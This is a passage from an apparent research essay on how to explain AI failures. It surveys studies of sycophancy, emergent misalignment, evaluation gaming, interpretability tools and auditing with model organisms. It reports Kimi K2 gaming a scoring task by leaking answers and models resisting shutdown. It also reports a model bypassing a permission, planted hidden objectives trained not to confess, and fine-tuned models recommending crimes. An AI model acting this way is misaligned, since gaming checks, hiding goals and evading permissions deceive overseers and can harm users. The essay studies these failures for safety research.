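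The argument looks even stronger for a language model. The weights, the prompt and the random numbers used to select tokens together determine what the model writes, so a complete list of the arithmetic would seem to leave no role for a wish to please the user. The argument does not rule out explanations that cite reward, however, because the reward acted earlier, by changing the weights.

Interventionists such as Woodward reply that a cause is something that makes a difference, and that a sufficient condition can include irrelevant detail. The philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon that pecks at anything red. When it pecks at a scarlet triangle, the scarlet color is sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too, so "because it was red" is the better explanation. Similarly, the exact activations in one run of Llama are sufficient for the answer B, but many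 other activations would also have produced B, as long as the opinion heads indicated that the user had chosen it.

Critics can answer that nobody can change the general property without also changing the details, which is the problem Baumgartner and Gebharter raised with the mimosa. The interventionist reply therefore works only if an intervention on the whole is allowed to change its parts. If that is allowed, the reply shows why higher-level explanations are useful for prediction and control.

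Craver and Bechtel reply that causes act within a level, while parts at a lower level make up a whole at a higher one. For example, when a heart attack stops a general's heart, a chain of physiological failures follows. These failures make up her death rather than causing it as a further event, so treating the failures and the death as separate events would count the same thing twice.

Craver and Bechtel assume that higher-level causes exist, so they do not refute Kim. But their example suggests a useful rule for dividing responsibility. If certain heads make up part of a model's tendency to defer, a researcher should not credit 60% of a failure to the heads and 40% to the tendency.

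### Four pairs of explanations

The opinion heads and the reward for agreement can belong to one causal chain. The heads help explain how Llama arrives at the user's answer, and the reward may explain why training strengthened them. But training a chat model involves much more than rewarding agreement, so the link between this reward and these heads is still an assumption.

Confusion and self-preservation compete as explanations of why a model resists shutdown, because they predict different results when the instructions are made clear. But some experiments of this kind can't distinguish between competing explanations. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics, describes a task in which Kimi K2 Thinking had to write a prompt that would improve another model's general mathematical ability. Kimi often put the answers to the practice problems into the prompt, but it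 stopped when the researchers made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this. They concluded that Kimi had shown poor judgement rather than a wish to game the score. However, a model that was knowingly gaming the score might also stop if it had to report on itself, so the result fits both explanations.

Researchers can test whether training data and incentives combine or compete as explanations by changing the reward while keeping the data the same. When Blank and colleagues reversed which reply in each training pair counted as better, OLMo 3 became less sycophantic instead of more. The failure therefore can't be explained by the texts alone, or by the reward alone, since the reward acted on a difference between the texts. If the failure had survived the reversal, exposure to the texts would have explained it better than the reward.

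The last pair concerns evaluation gaming. A model may behave better in tests than in use because it recognises tests, or because its safety training covered situations like the tests better than situations like ordinary use. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give a clear example of a gap that does not depend on recognising a test. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. A developer who used only the standard questions would have missed this misalignment, but users might have encountered it.

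| Explanations | What they disagree about | Experiment that would decide | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion heads; rewarded agreement | Nothing, unless one claims to be the whole explanation | Train with and without the reward, then compare the heads' effects | Combine, though the link is untested |
| Confusion; self-preservation | Whether clear instructions end the resistance to shutdown | State which instruction takes priority | Compete, and the result favours confusion |
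| Training data; incentive | Whether the same texts produce the failure under a different reward | Reverse which replies training favours | Combine for sycophancy in OLMo 3 |
| Recognising tests; uneven safety training | Whether the gap depends on the model's recognising a test | Use matched tasks and undo only the difference in recognition | Compete over how much of the gap each explains, with no general answer yet |

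### When a motive explains something

A motive need not compete with a mechanism. If some internal state makes a model pursue approval, then the attention heads that carry out this motive are parts of it. It is harder to decide whether the motive explains anything than whether it competes with the mechanism.

One defence of explaining behaviour by motives is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. An opponent can predict a chess program's next move without knowing its code, by supposing that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. Dennett held that if this strategy reliably predicts a system's behaviour, the system really does have beliefs and desires.

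*If we had a misalignment warning shot* similarly treats motivations as "simple, easy-to-describe factors" that help explain behaviour in many contexts. Laziness in Kimi K2 Thinking fits this description, since the laziness hypothesis correctly predicted that Kimi would take fewer shortcuts when there was less work to avoid. An investigator can learn this without first finding a circuit for laziness.

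The main doubt about this approach, which the essay credits to Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, is that a model may have no single belief or motive to find. It might represent a belief at one token position but not at another, or one circuit might drive an action while another represents disapproval of it. The underlying network may also be influenced by factors that the assistant character it portrays is unaware of. Kimi's opposite verdicts on its own cheating and on a transcript of the same cheating are at least consistent with a divided system of this kind.

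Motives are still useful, but this doubt limits how far one can extrapolate from them. A model that blackmails someone in one scenario is not necessarily unethical in general.

If the only evidence for a motive is the behaviour it is supposed to explain, the motive merely summarises that behaviour. It does more if it predicts what the model will do in situations the investigator did not use to identify it, and does so better than a simpler explanation. In the essay's example, two models each send money to an address that differs by one letter from a friend's. One is following a hidden instruction to divert the payment. The other is doing its job honestly, but the researchers have altered its records to list the wrong address as the friend's. The transcripts may look alike, but if someone corrected the records, the honest model should pay the friend and the other should still divert the money.

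The case would be stronger still if an internal state of the model differed naturally between runs with and without the behaviour, and if changing that state changed several behaviours that serve the same end. If changing it affected only one phrasing, the state would look more like a verbal habit than a motive.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied attempt to combine several kinds of explanation concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions 20% of the time, and to a wider set of 48 questions 6% of the time. The broad misbehaviour largely disappeared when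 the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the result to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and the correct ones did not. When asked how to make money quickly, for example, the model trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

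The same researchers trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning. One grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones, on the same kinds of question. Rewarding inaccurate answers produced broad misalignment in many cases, although nobody had given the model bad answers to copy. Emergent misalignment therefore does not always require text from a badly behaved model. The experiment does not completely separate the effects of data and incentives, because the reward also changed which answers the model wrote and then learned from.

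To look for a cause inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the model's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction in the activations. On 44 test prompts, they compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, selected 1,000 whose activity had increased, and steered the model with each one.

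Of the ten features with the strongest effects, the most effective was one labelled "toxic persona". It responded to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to make a chatbot play an unrestricted character. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and steering away from it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one.

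One proposed explanation is that GPT-4o learned during pretraining to write in the voices of many kinds of character. Fine-tuning on bad advice then strengthens a character who would give it, because this makes the training examples easier to predict. The same character would also recommend crimes, so the misbehaviour spreads.

Several of the paper's results suggest that more than one character is involved. Six of the other nine features concerned sarcasm or something similar. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, a level at which the tests detected no misalignment. It may therefore be a useful warning sign, but a rise in its activity is not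 always enough to produce visible misbehaviour.

### Which parts of the persona explanation hold up

Later work confirms that such features can produce misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models. Steering an aligned Gemma 3 model with one feature made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Steering with random features had almost no effect.

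The features whose activity had increased most were not the ones with the strongest steering effects. The feature that best induced misalignment in an aligned model sometimes failed to remove it from a misaligned one. So the fact that a feature can cause misbehaviour is weak evidence that it did so in a particular fine-tuned model.

Removing a direction gives more relevant evidence. Nadaf describes a 2025 experiment in which Soligo and colleagues found a direction by comparing a misaligned model with the original. Removing it from every layer reduced misalignment from 17% to 0.25%. Nadaf instead extracted a small set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B before any misalignment training, by having the model read identical replies under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. Removing these directions from a misaligned model eliminated only 36% of its misalignment.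 The remaining misalignment may depend on something fine-tuning added, or the removal may have been less effective.

Nadaf also removed the directions throughout fine-tuning. Misalignment then fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

Nadaf uses these results to decide between two explanations of why the narrow lesson spreads. On the inference account, bad advice is evidence about what kind of author is writing, and the model revises a general picture of that author. On the accumulation account, training makes changes that help with the narrow task, and some of those changes happen to affect other behaviour. Removing the persona directions prevented misalignment, which Nadaf argues supports the inference account.

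The experiment separates the two explanations less well than it seems to, because the model also stopped giving the narrow bad advice it was trained to give. If removing the directions prevented the model from learning to give that advice, there was no narrow behaviour to generalise, and both explanations predict no misalignment. A better intervention would leave the narrow behaviour intact and only stop it from generalising.

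If the inference account is right, framing insecure code as educational should also protect the model. In Nadaf's fine-tuning runs, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on ordinary insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational version looked safe on ordinary questions but became misaligned when the prompt contained cues from the training data, so the framing may have taught it to misbehave in response to those cues.

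### One persona or many local lessons?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival to the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that fine-tuned models misbehave most on prompts that resemble their training data. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from its average activations on the training data. They also scored how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, more distant prompts tended to get less evil answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. They grouped prompts with similar distances before averaging the scores, so the relationship is probably weaker for individual prompts.

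They also rewrote the training data without changing its content, for example turning medical advice into code, which roughly halved misalignment on average. In Olmo 3.1, the directions for misalignment from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

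These results are strong evidence against a single direction that explains every case. They also limit what others can conclude from finding shared components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked each version's attention heads by how far the heads moved activations towards misalignment, and three of the top five were the same in all three versions. Replacing the top five heads' outputs with the original model's cut misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial version and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical version. But all three datasets consisted of advice, so the same heads might not matter after training on code.

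Li and colleagues go further and conclude that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from adopting an evil persona. When they instructed the original models to be evil, distance predicted the evil answers much less well on average. Olmo was an exception, with a correlation of −0.66 under the instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. An instruction to be evil also applies to every prompt, whereas a persona learned in fine-tuning might become active only on prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data.

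The two explanations therefore compete only if the persona is assumed to be equally active on every prompt. Otherwise, distance can explain why misbehaviour appears on one prompt rather than another, and the persona can explain how the model produces it. Researchers could test this by suppressing the persona features and checking whether distance still predicts misbehaviour. If it did, the model would have some other way of generalising what it learned.

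A feature can also contribute to more than one failure. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, looked for features that made bad replies more likely than good replies to the same prompt. They studied one model with emergent misalignment and another that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have. The top feature in both was the same one, associated with provocative political argument. Steering aligned models towards it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Sycophancy and emergent misalignment may therefore share part of a mechanism, but this does not show that they share all of it or have the same motive.

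### Does the persona amount to a motive?

Misaligned models sometimes describe themselves as harmful. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers, then on correct ones. They scored the models' harmfulness and stated harmful intentions from 0 to 1. After training on wrong answers, harmfulness averaged 0.71 and stated harmful intentions averaged 0.92. After training on correct answers, stated harmful intentions fell to 0.09, but harmfulness fell only to 0.43.

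The harmfulness score used the worst of ten replies, so the two scales are not directly comparable. Still, the models stopped choosing harmful intentions on a questionnaire while continuing to give some harmful replies. Their stated intentions provide some evidence of how they have changed, but do not reliably indicate a motive that controls their behaviour.

The persona features meet part of the standard for a motive, because changing them affects many kinds of answers at once. But in most of these tests the model answers one question at a time, so they cannot show whether it would keep pursuing one aim by different means or is merely playing a nasty character.

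### Which joins researchers have tested

A combined explanation would trace the broad misbehaviour from pretraining text through the persona features and the narrow training data. The link between pretraining text and the persona features has the least support. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many about villains and domination. But they did not have the models' actual pretraining data or train new models without such documents.

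Fine-tuning models on the documents did not produce coherent misalignment. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material produced it in up to 10.4% of replies. When the questions and answers were based on random documents, the rate for the same fine-tuned model was about 4%. So the topic matters, but so does either the question-and-answer format or some property of machine-written text.

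| Join | Main evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text creates the persona features | Related web documents activate them | Assumed |
| Narrow bad data strengthen the features | Comparisons of models trained on good and bad answers | Tested |
| The features grow because they help predict the bad answers | It would explain the change | Assumed |
| Certain heads move activations towards misalignment | Copying their outputs into the original model | Tested in one small model, on advice data |
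| The heads cause misbehaviour by way of that direction | Separate experiments on the heads and the direction | Assumed |
| Persona features or directions affect broad misbehaviour | Steering and removal | Tested in several models, but their share of the effect varies |
| Narrow bad data cause broad misbehaviour | Fine-tuning on good and bad answers | Tested, with strong effects of format and context |

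The evidence for these links comes from different models, and researchers do not always use "persona" for the same direction. The link between the heads and the direction would be fairly easy to test in the model that Haseeb and Tahir used. They could replace the heads' outputs with those of the original model, as before, and then restore only the activations along the misalignment direction to their fine-tuned values. If the misbehaviour returned, the heads would be acting largely through that direction. If it did not, the heads would have to be influencing the model's answers in some other way.

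## Testing whether the explanation is correct

The persona account of emergent misalignment describes one way the misbehaviour could arise, but nobody has tested some of its links, such as the one from pretraining text to the persona features. Showing that the misbehaviour actually arises this way requires further evidence, even if the account is coherent.

### How-possibly and how-actually

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver defines a how-possibly model as a loosely constrained conjecture about the parts that might produce a behaviour. A how-actually model describes the real parts, activities and organisation that produce it. How-plausibly models lie in between and are more or less consistent with what researchers already know about the parts.

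His main example is the nerve impulse. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley published equations that predict its size, shape and speed in the giant nerve fibre of a squid. They suggested that particles move within the cell membrane and let sodium through. But they wrote that the success of the equations was no evidence for this mechanism, because very different equations would probably have predicted the impulse equally well. Biochemists later isolated the proteins that let ions through the membrane, called ion channels, and Hodgkin and Huxley's particles turned out to be a useful fiction.

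Two proposed mechanisms can predict the same behaviour under normal conditions but not under unusual ones. Craver therefore wants an explanation to cover what blocks a behaviour, what alters it, and what by-products it has. For example, when a sodium channel opens, a tiny electric charge moves across the membrane. This movement apparently has no function in the nerve, but every serious model of the channel has to account for it. Sycophancy may also have by-products that help test an explanation. If Llama's opinion heads carry a pointer to the option the user named, they should do so even when the user names the correct option and the answer stays the same.

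Craver also lists signs that a part is real. Researchers can detect it by several independent methods, use it to change other things, and find it under the conditions they want to explain. The opinion heads do fairly well by this standard, since patching, ablation and probes all identify them. But these methods all work on the same activations, so they are less independent than, say, electron microscopy and protein sequencing.

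### Predicting the result of a new experiment

An explanation written after an experiment will usually fit that experiment. It is more impressive if it predicts a result its author has not seen. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, judge explanations by whether they help an observer predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt.

An automated system called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) does this on a large scale. It samples 30 responses from a model to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour. An agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments on each flagged behaviour. In each experiment, it edits the prompt, samples new responses and measures how the rate of the behaviour changes. A separate judge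 then scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Each investigation costs about $1 to $2.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, although the code returns values from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it.

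Karvonen and colleagues rely only on the measured results, because many of the agent's written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they take up to two edits that changed the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and up to two that changed it by at most 15. A predictor model reads the original conversation and a description of one edit, then estimates the probability that the edit changes the rate by at least 30 points. The ineffective edits are hard to rule out, because the agent thought them promising enough to try.

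Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and a sparse autoencoder lists the active features with a label for each. The table gives the AUROC for telling effective edits from ineffective ones, on 1,294 claims about Gemma.

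| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved the predictions of any model, and two of them made Gemini's worse. The tools also did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. They still did not help after Claude Fable 5 optimised the prompts and settings for each tool overnight.

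### Why the tools did not help

The tools affected the predictors' answers. The natural-language autoencoder made Opus 4.8 more likely to answer that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective edits but fell from 73% to 63% on effective ones.

One of the misleading cases involved a question about the streaming site Twitch. Gemma filled in the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had correctly traced the name to the default setting.

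The tools' outputs usually mentioned the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the conversation. The predictor needed the causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions stated such a link for only 0.6% of the effective edits examined.

Supporters of these tools often recommend them for suggesting hypotheses rather than confirming them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are not many, but they suggest that how-possibly explanations are now easy to produce and that the hard part is choosing between them.

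Karvonen and colleagues found no sign that a model can observe the causes of its own behaviour in a way that outsiders cannot, so their results give no reason to favour a model's own choice between explanations. They trained models to predict how prompt edits would affect them, and the models became much better at it. But Qwen3-8B predicted its own behaviour no better than Llama-3.1-8B did when both were trained on the same data about Qwen.

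### How far the negative result reaches

A companion post, also called *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), gives reasons to interpret the result cautiously. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story. Anthropic uses these tools on more sophisticated conduct, such as writing code to fool a grader, which a model may represent more clearly. The tools also matter most where nobody can design a clean edit, such as when a model may have recognised a test without saying so.

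They also give reasons not to dismiss the result. If the tools do not help with simple causes that are easy to check, they are less likely to help with causes that nobody can check. Anthropic's reports on its models often describe what a model believed, for example that it regarded bypassing a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if it means the model would have respected the permission had it thought bypassing it was illegitimate, and usually no experiment has tested that. A tool may also read an activation after the model has acted, when the activation may represent past deception rather than an intention to deceive. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims from such tools are only suggestive evidence.

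Their result does not count against activation patching or steering, which they excluded because changing a model's activations comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. The evidence for Llama's opinion heads is therefore unaffected. The result is more relevant to evaluation gaming, where researchers often use activations to detect that a model recognizes a test, then infer that this recognition influenced the model.

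Successful prediction isn't enough to establish a mechanism. Craver points out that one can predict the sunrise from a rooster's daily rhythm, but the rooster doesn't explain the sunrise. An explanation based on a model's internal parts has to predict what happens when researchers change those parts, not only when they change the prompt.

### Recovering an answer that somebody planted

Nobody knows the true cause of most natural failures, so researchers can train a model organism with a known flaw and see whether investigators find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model had a hidden objective, a form of sycophancy directed at reward models rather than users. Teams that did not know the objective identified it with several techniques, including inspecting the features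 of a sparse autoencoder.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of game into a benchmark with 56 models and 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, deference to users and secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, the researchers trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every version not to confess, using a milder method for one version of each pair and a more robust one for the other.

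An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective tools had another model write many varied prompts for the target. The best of these, which made the target continue raw text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58.0%.

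Tools that use a model's internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, but made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. Steering the target towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%. Some tools produced useful evidence when the researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent, which sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for a signal, or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis.

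AuditBench mainly tests whether an investigator can identify what a model does. An agent that correctly reports "this model defers to users" has described the behaviour without explaining it. The game with the hidden objective came closer to testing explanations, because one objective can explain many separate behaviours.

### When the planted flaw is too easy to read

Narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a model's activations that can make a planted flaw unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* measures this advantage in 33 model organisms. An agent that was given information about how each model's activations differed from the original model's, and could send five prompts to both, identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without this information did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

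The likely reason is that all the fine-tuning examples share a subject, so the network can reduce its prediction errors by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers removed this constant component, three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text. Chat training, which uses much more varied data, left little or no such trace.

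The study recommends mixing in unrelated data to make model organisms more realistic, but this may not work reliably. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four.

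How easily the tools found a quirk depended heavily on how the model had acquired it. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers built them into the model's original preference training, and they were also hard to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's replies. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in models trained by imitation and 41.1% of the time in the others. The models had only about a billion weights each, so these figures may not carry over to larger ones. Even so, success on model organisms that share one training method is weak evidence that an interpretability tool works in general.

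Natural failures may also differ from planted ones in where the cause lies. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept missing from the prompt, so an investigator can look for such concepts. In a natural failure like Gemma's coding mistake, the cause is an ordinary feature of the prompt, and nothing in the activations looks unusual.

### Two models that act alike

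A stricter test would use pairs of models that behave alike for different reasons. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one such pair, in which both models send money to the wrong address, one because of a hidden instruction and the other because altered records misled it. An investigator would have to say which model is which, and the people who built the pair would know the answer. Someone who only described the behaviour would do no better than chance. Guessing would get at least nine of ten such pairs right only about 1% of the time.

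The models in this example differ in their instructions and records rather than in their training, so traces of fine-tuning cannot reveal the answer. Pairs that differ in training would need more care. For evaluation gaming, researchers could train one model to behave well whenever it recognises a test, and another to behave well on the kinds of task that tests contain, whether or not it recognises a test. Both would behave better in tests than in use. The two training sets would have to be similar in subject, style and size to keep the comparison fair.

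### Two algorithms that fit one network

Two different explanations can both pass all these tests. Causal abstraction defines precisely when a network carries out a simpler algorithm. There must be a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, and changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

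Researchers usually run the network on a second input, copy the activations that correspond to one of the algorithm's variables into the first run, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of matches is called interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose that a network receives three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Let ⊕ mean "1 if the two values differ, otherwise 0". Two algorithms can do this task:

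Algorithm 1: s = a ⊕ b, then output s ⊕ c

Algorithm 2: t = b ⊕ c, then output a ⊕ t

Suppose also that one layer of the network only stores a, b and c in separate units, and that later layers do all the computation. The first input is (1, 0, 0) and the second is (1, 1, 0).

To test Algorithm 1, a researcher describes the layer by the values of s, b and c instead of a, b and c. The researcher then sets s in the first run to its value in the second input, 0, and leaves b and c at 0. Since s is a ⊕ b, a must also be 0. The layer then holds (0, 0, 0), and the network outputs 0. Algorithm 1 also gives 0 ⊕ 0 = 0.

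To test Algorithm 2, the researcher describes the same layer using a, t and c. In the second input, t is 1. Setting t to 1 in the first run while keeping a and c fixed makes b equal to 1, so the layer holds (1, 1, 0) and the network again outputs 0. Algorithm 2 also gives 0, since 1 ⊕ 1 = 0.

The same procedure works for every pair of inputs, so both algorithms fit perfectly. But s and t come from the researcher's redescription of the layer, not from the layer's own computation.

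Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. If researchers may use any map, however complicated, then any algorithm fits any network under certain assumptions, mainly that the network performs the task, that no layer loses information about the input, and that changing any layer can produce any output.

They also found such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads that two people were together and that one of them gave something away, and has to name the recipient. Models with random weights cannot do this, but the researchers found maps under which an algorithm for the task fitted these models with 100% accuracy. A perfect fit is therefore evidence that a model uses an algorithm only if something restricts the map.

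Testing a map on new inputs and requiring it to be linear both help. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. In the largest model they tested, simple linear maps fit well only once the model had learned the task. But requiring linear maps assumes that networks store information linearly, which is not always true. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be.

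### Counting the explanations of a small network

Even without complicated maps, one network can have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to output 1 when its two inputs differ. The network was small enough for them to list its possible circuits, the parts that connect its inputs to its output, and 85 of these could do the task perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, each of the 85 had about 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, which makes more than 45,000 explanations in total.

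The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network where each one fitted. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network. Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

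These networks are tiny, and language models learn far more varied tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. They also found 3,209 circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

Having several explanations isn't always a problem. Méloux and colleagues note that a researcher who only wants to predict or control a model can use any explanation that lets them do that. It matters more when two explanations predict different results for an experiment that nobody has run. A circuit that can do a task by itself may not be the one the full network relies on. This is the difference between a how-possibly and a how-actually explanation. Changing one part while the rest of the network keeps running gives better evidence of what the network relies on than testing the circuit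 by itself.

Chen and colleagues did this with the opinion heads by copying the heads' actual outputs rather than searching for a map. The objection about unrestricted maps therefore hardly affects their claim that the heads influence Llama's answer. Their interpretation of what information the heads carry is less certain, because the heads may indicate any option the text asserts rather than the one the user believes. Copying outputs between prompts that attribute the same claim to the user, to a stranger and to nobody would help distinguish these possibilities.

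### Matching the claim to the evidence

Many disputes about interpretability arise because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using Judea Pearl's three-step ladder. Observations support claims about association. Interventions support claims about what happens when something is changed under the tested conditions. Counterfactual claims, which are about what would have happened in a particular case, need the strongest evidence.

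In evaluation gaming, a probe that separates tests from ordinary use establishes an association. If steering against the probe's direction makes the model misbehave more often, that establishes the effect of an intervention. Neither result establishes the counterfactual claim that the model behaved well in a particular run only because it recognised the test.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. With a language model, unlike with a patient in a drug trial, researchers can rerun the same prompt with the same random numbers and change a single activation. They still have to show that the change removed the model's recognition of the test and nothing else.

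Other methods also test only part of an explanation. Researchers label a feature by the texts that activate it, and a good label lets them predict when the feature will be active, but not whether it affects behaviour. If removing a circuit changes the results on the tested prompts, other circuits may still be partly responsible, and the circuit may not matter on other prompts.

| Claim | Evidence usually offered | Evidence that would settle it |
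|---|---|---|
| A feature of the prompt causes the failure | The model's stated reasons, or one prompt edit | Correct predictions for several new edits that change only that feature in different ways |
| The model recognises tests | A probe that separates benchmark questions from chat | A probe that still works on new pairs of tests and real tasks matched in format, subject and length |
| Recognising tests causes better behaviour in tests | Remarks about tests, or a steering effect | Matched tasks on which undoing only the natural difference in recognition removes the gap |
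| Certain components produce the failure | Removing them changes the behaviour | Swapping their ordinary outputs in both directions, with the predicted results on new prompts and a check for backup components |
| The network uses a particular algorithm | High interchange intervention accuracy | A good fit on new inputs with a simple map, a poor fit in random networks, and an experiment that rules out rival algorithms |
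| Certain training data caused the disposition | Similar examples or high influence scores | Retraining without those data, over several random seeds, compared with removing other data |
| A reward caused the disposition | The behaviour scores well | Retraining with only the reward changed |
| The model acted from a motive or belief | The model's own account, or an activation-reading tool | An internal state that, when changed, alters several behaviours serving the same end, including in new situations |
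| A method finds the real causes of failures | Success on one set of model organisms | Success on flaws planted in many different ways, and on pairs of models that act alike for different reasons |

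## Judging whether the explanation is complete

An explanation can be correct and still leave out much of a failure. For example, there is good evidence that the opinion heads influence Llama's answers, but they explain little of why the model also changes its answer when asked only "Are you sure?". Whether this gap makes the explanation incomplete depends on which failure it is meant to cover and on what "complete" means.

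### More detail or more relevant detail

In *Explaining the Brain*, Craver set a demanding ideal that a complete mechanistic explanation includes all the components relevant to the phenomenon, and only those. He used mutual manipulability to test which components are relevant.

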